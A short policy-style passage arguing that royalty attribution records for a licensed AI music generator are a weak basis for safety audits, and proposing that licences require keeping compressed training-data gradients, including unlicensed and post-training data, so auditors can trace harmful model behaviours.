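A licensed music service could be easier to audit because calculating royalties already requires the licensed works and the exact model. If STIM's monthly attribution reports showed one catalogue's share doubling after an update, an auditor would know to examine that catalogue first.

Payment records would be a poor basis for an audit. They cover only licensed works, but the behavior being audited may come from music that the developer owns or scraped without permission. They probably also omit the conversations, ratings and preference data used after the main training run, because nobody earns royalties on those. In a music generator, this later data could affect whether the model refuses a request for hateful lyrics.

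Payout rules discard more of the information an audit needs. Setting negative scores to zero hides works that made an output less likely, and dropping scores below a cut-off removes small contributions that may matter together. Totals for each catalogue don't show which songs were responsible. The scores also reflect what users generated that month, so a rare but dangerous behaviour would barely affect them.

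Auditors could make better use of the compressed gradients that methods such as LoGra save. Using the same model, they could compare the saved gradients with the gradient of a harmful behaviour instead of that of a generated song. A licence could require the attributor to keep the gradients, the model that produced them and the original scores, including the negative ones. The developer would also have to add its unlicensed and post-training data to the same store, even though nobody would be paid for that data.
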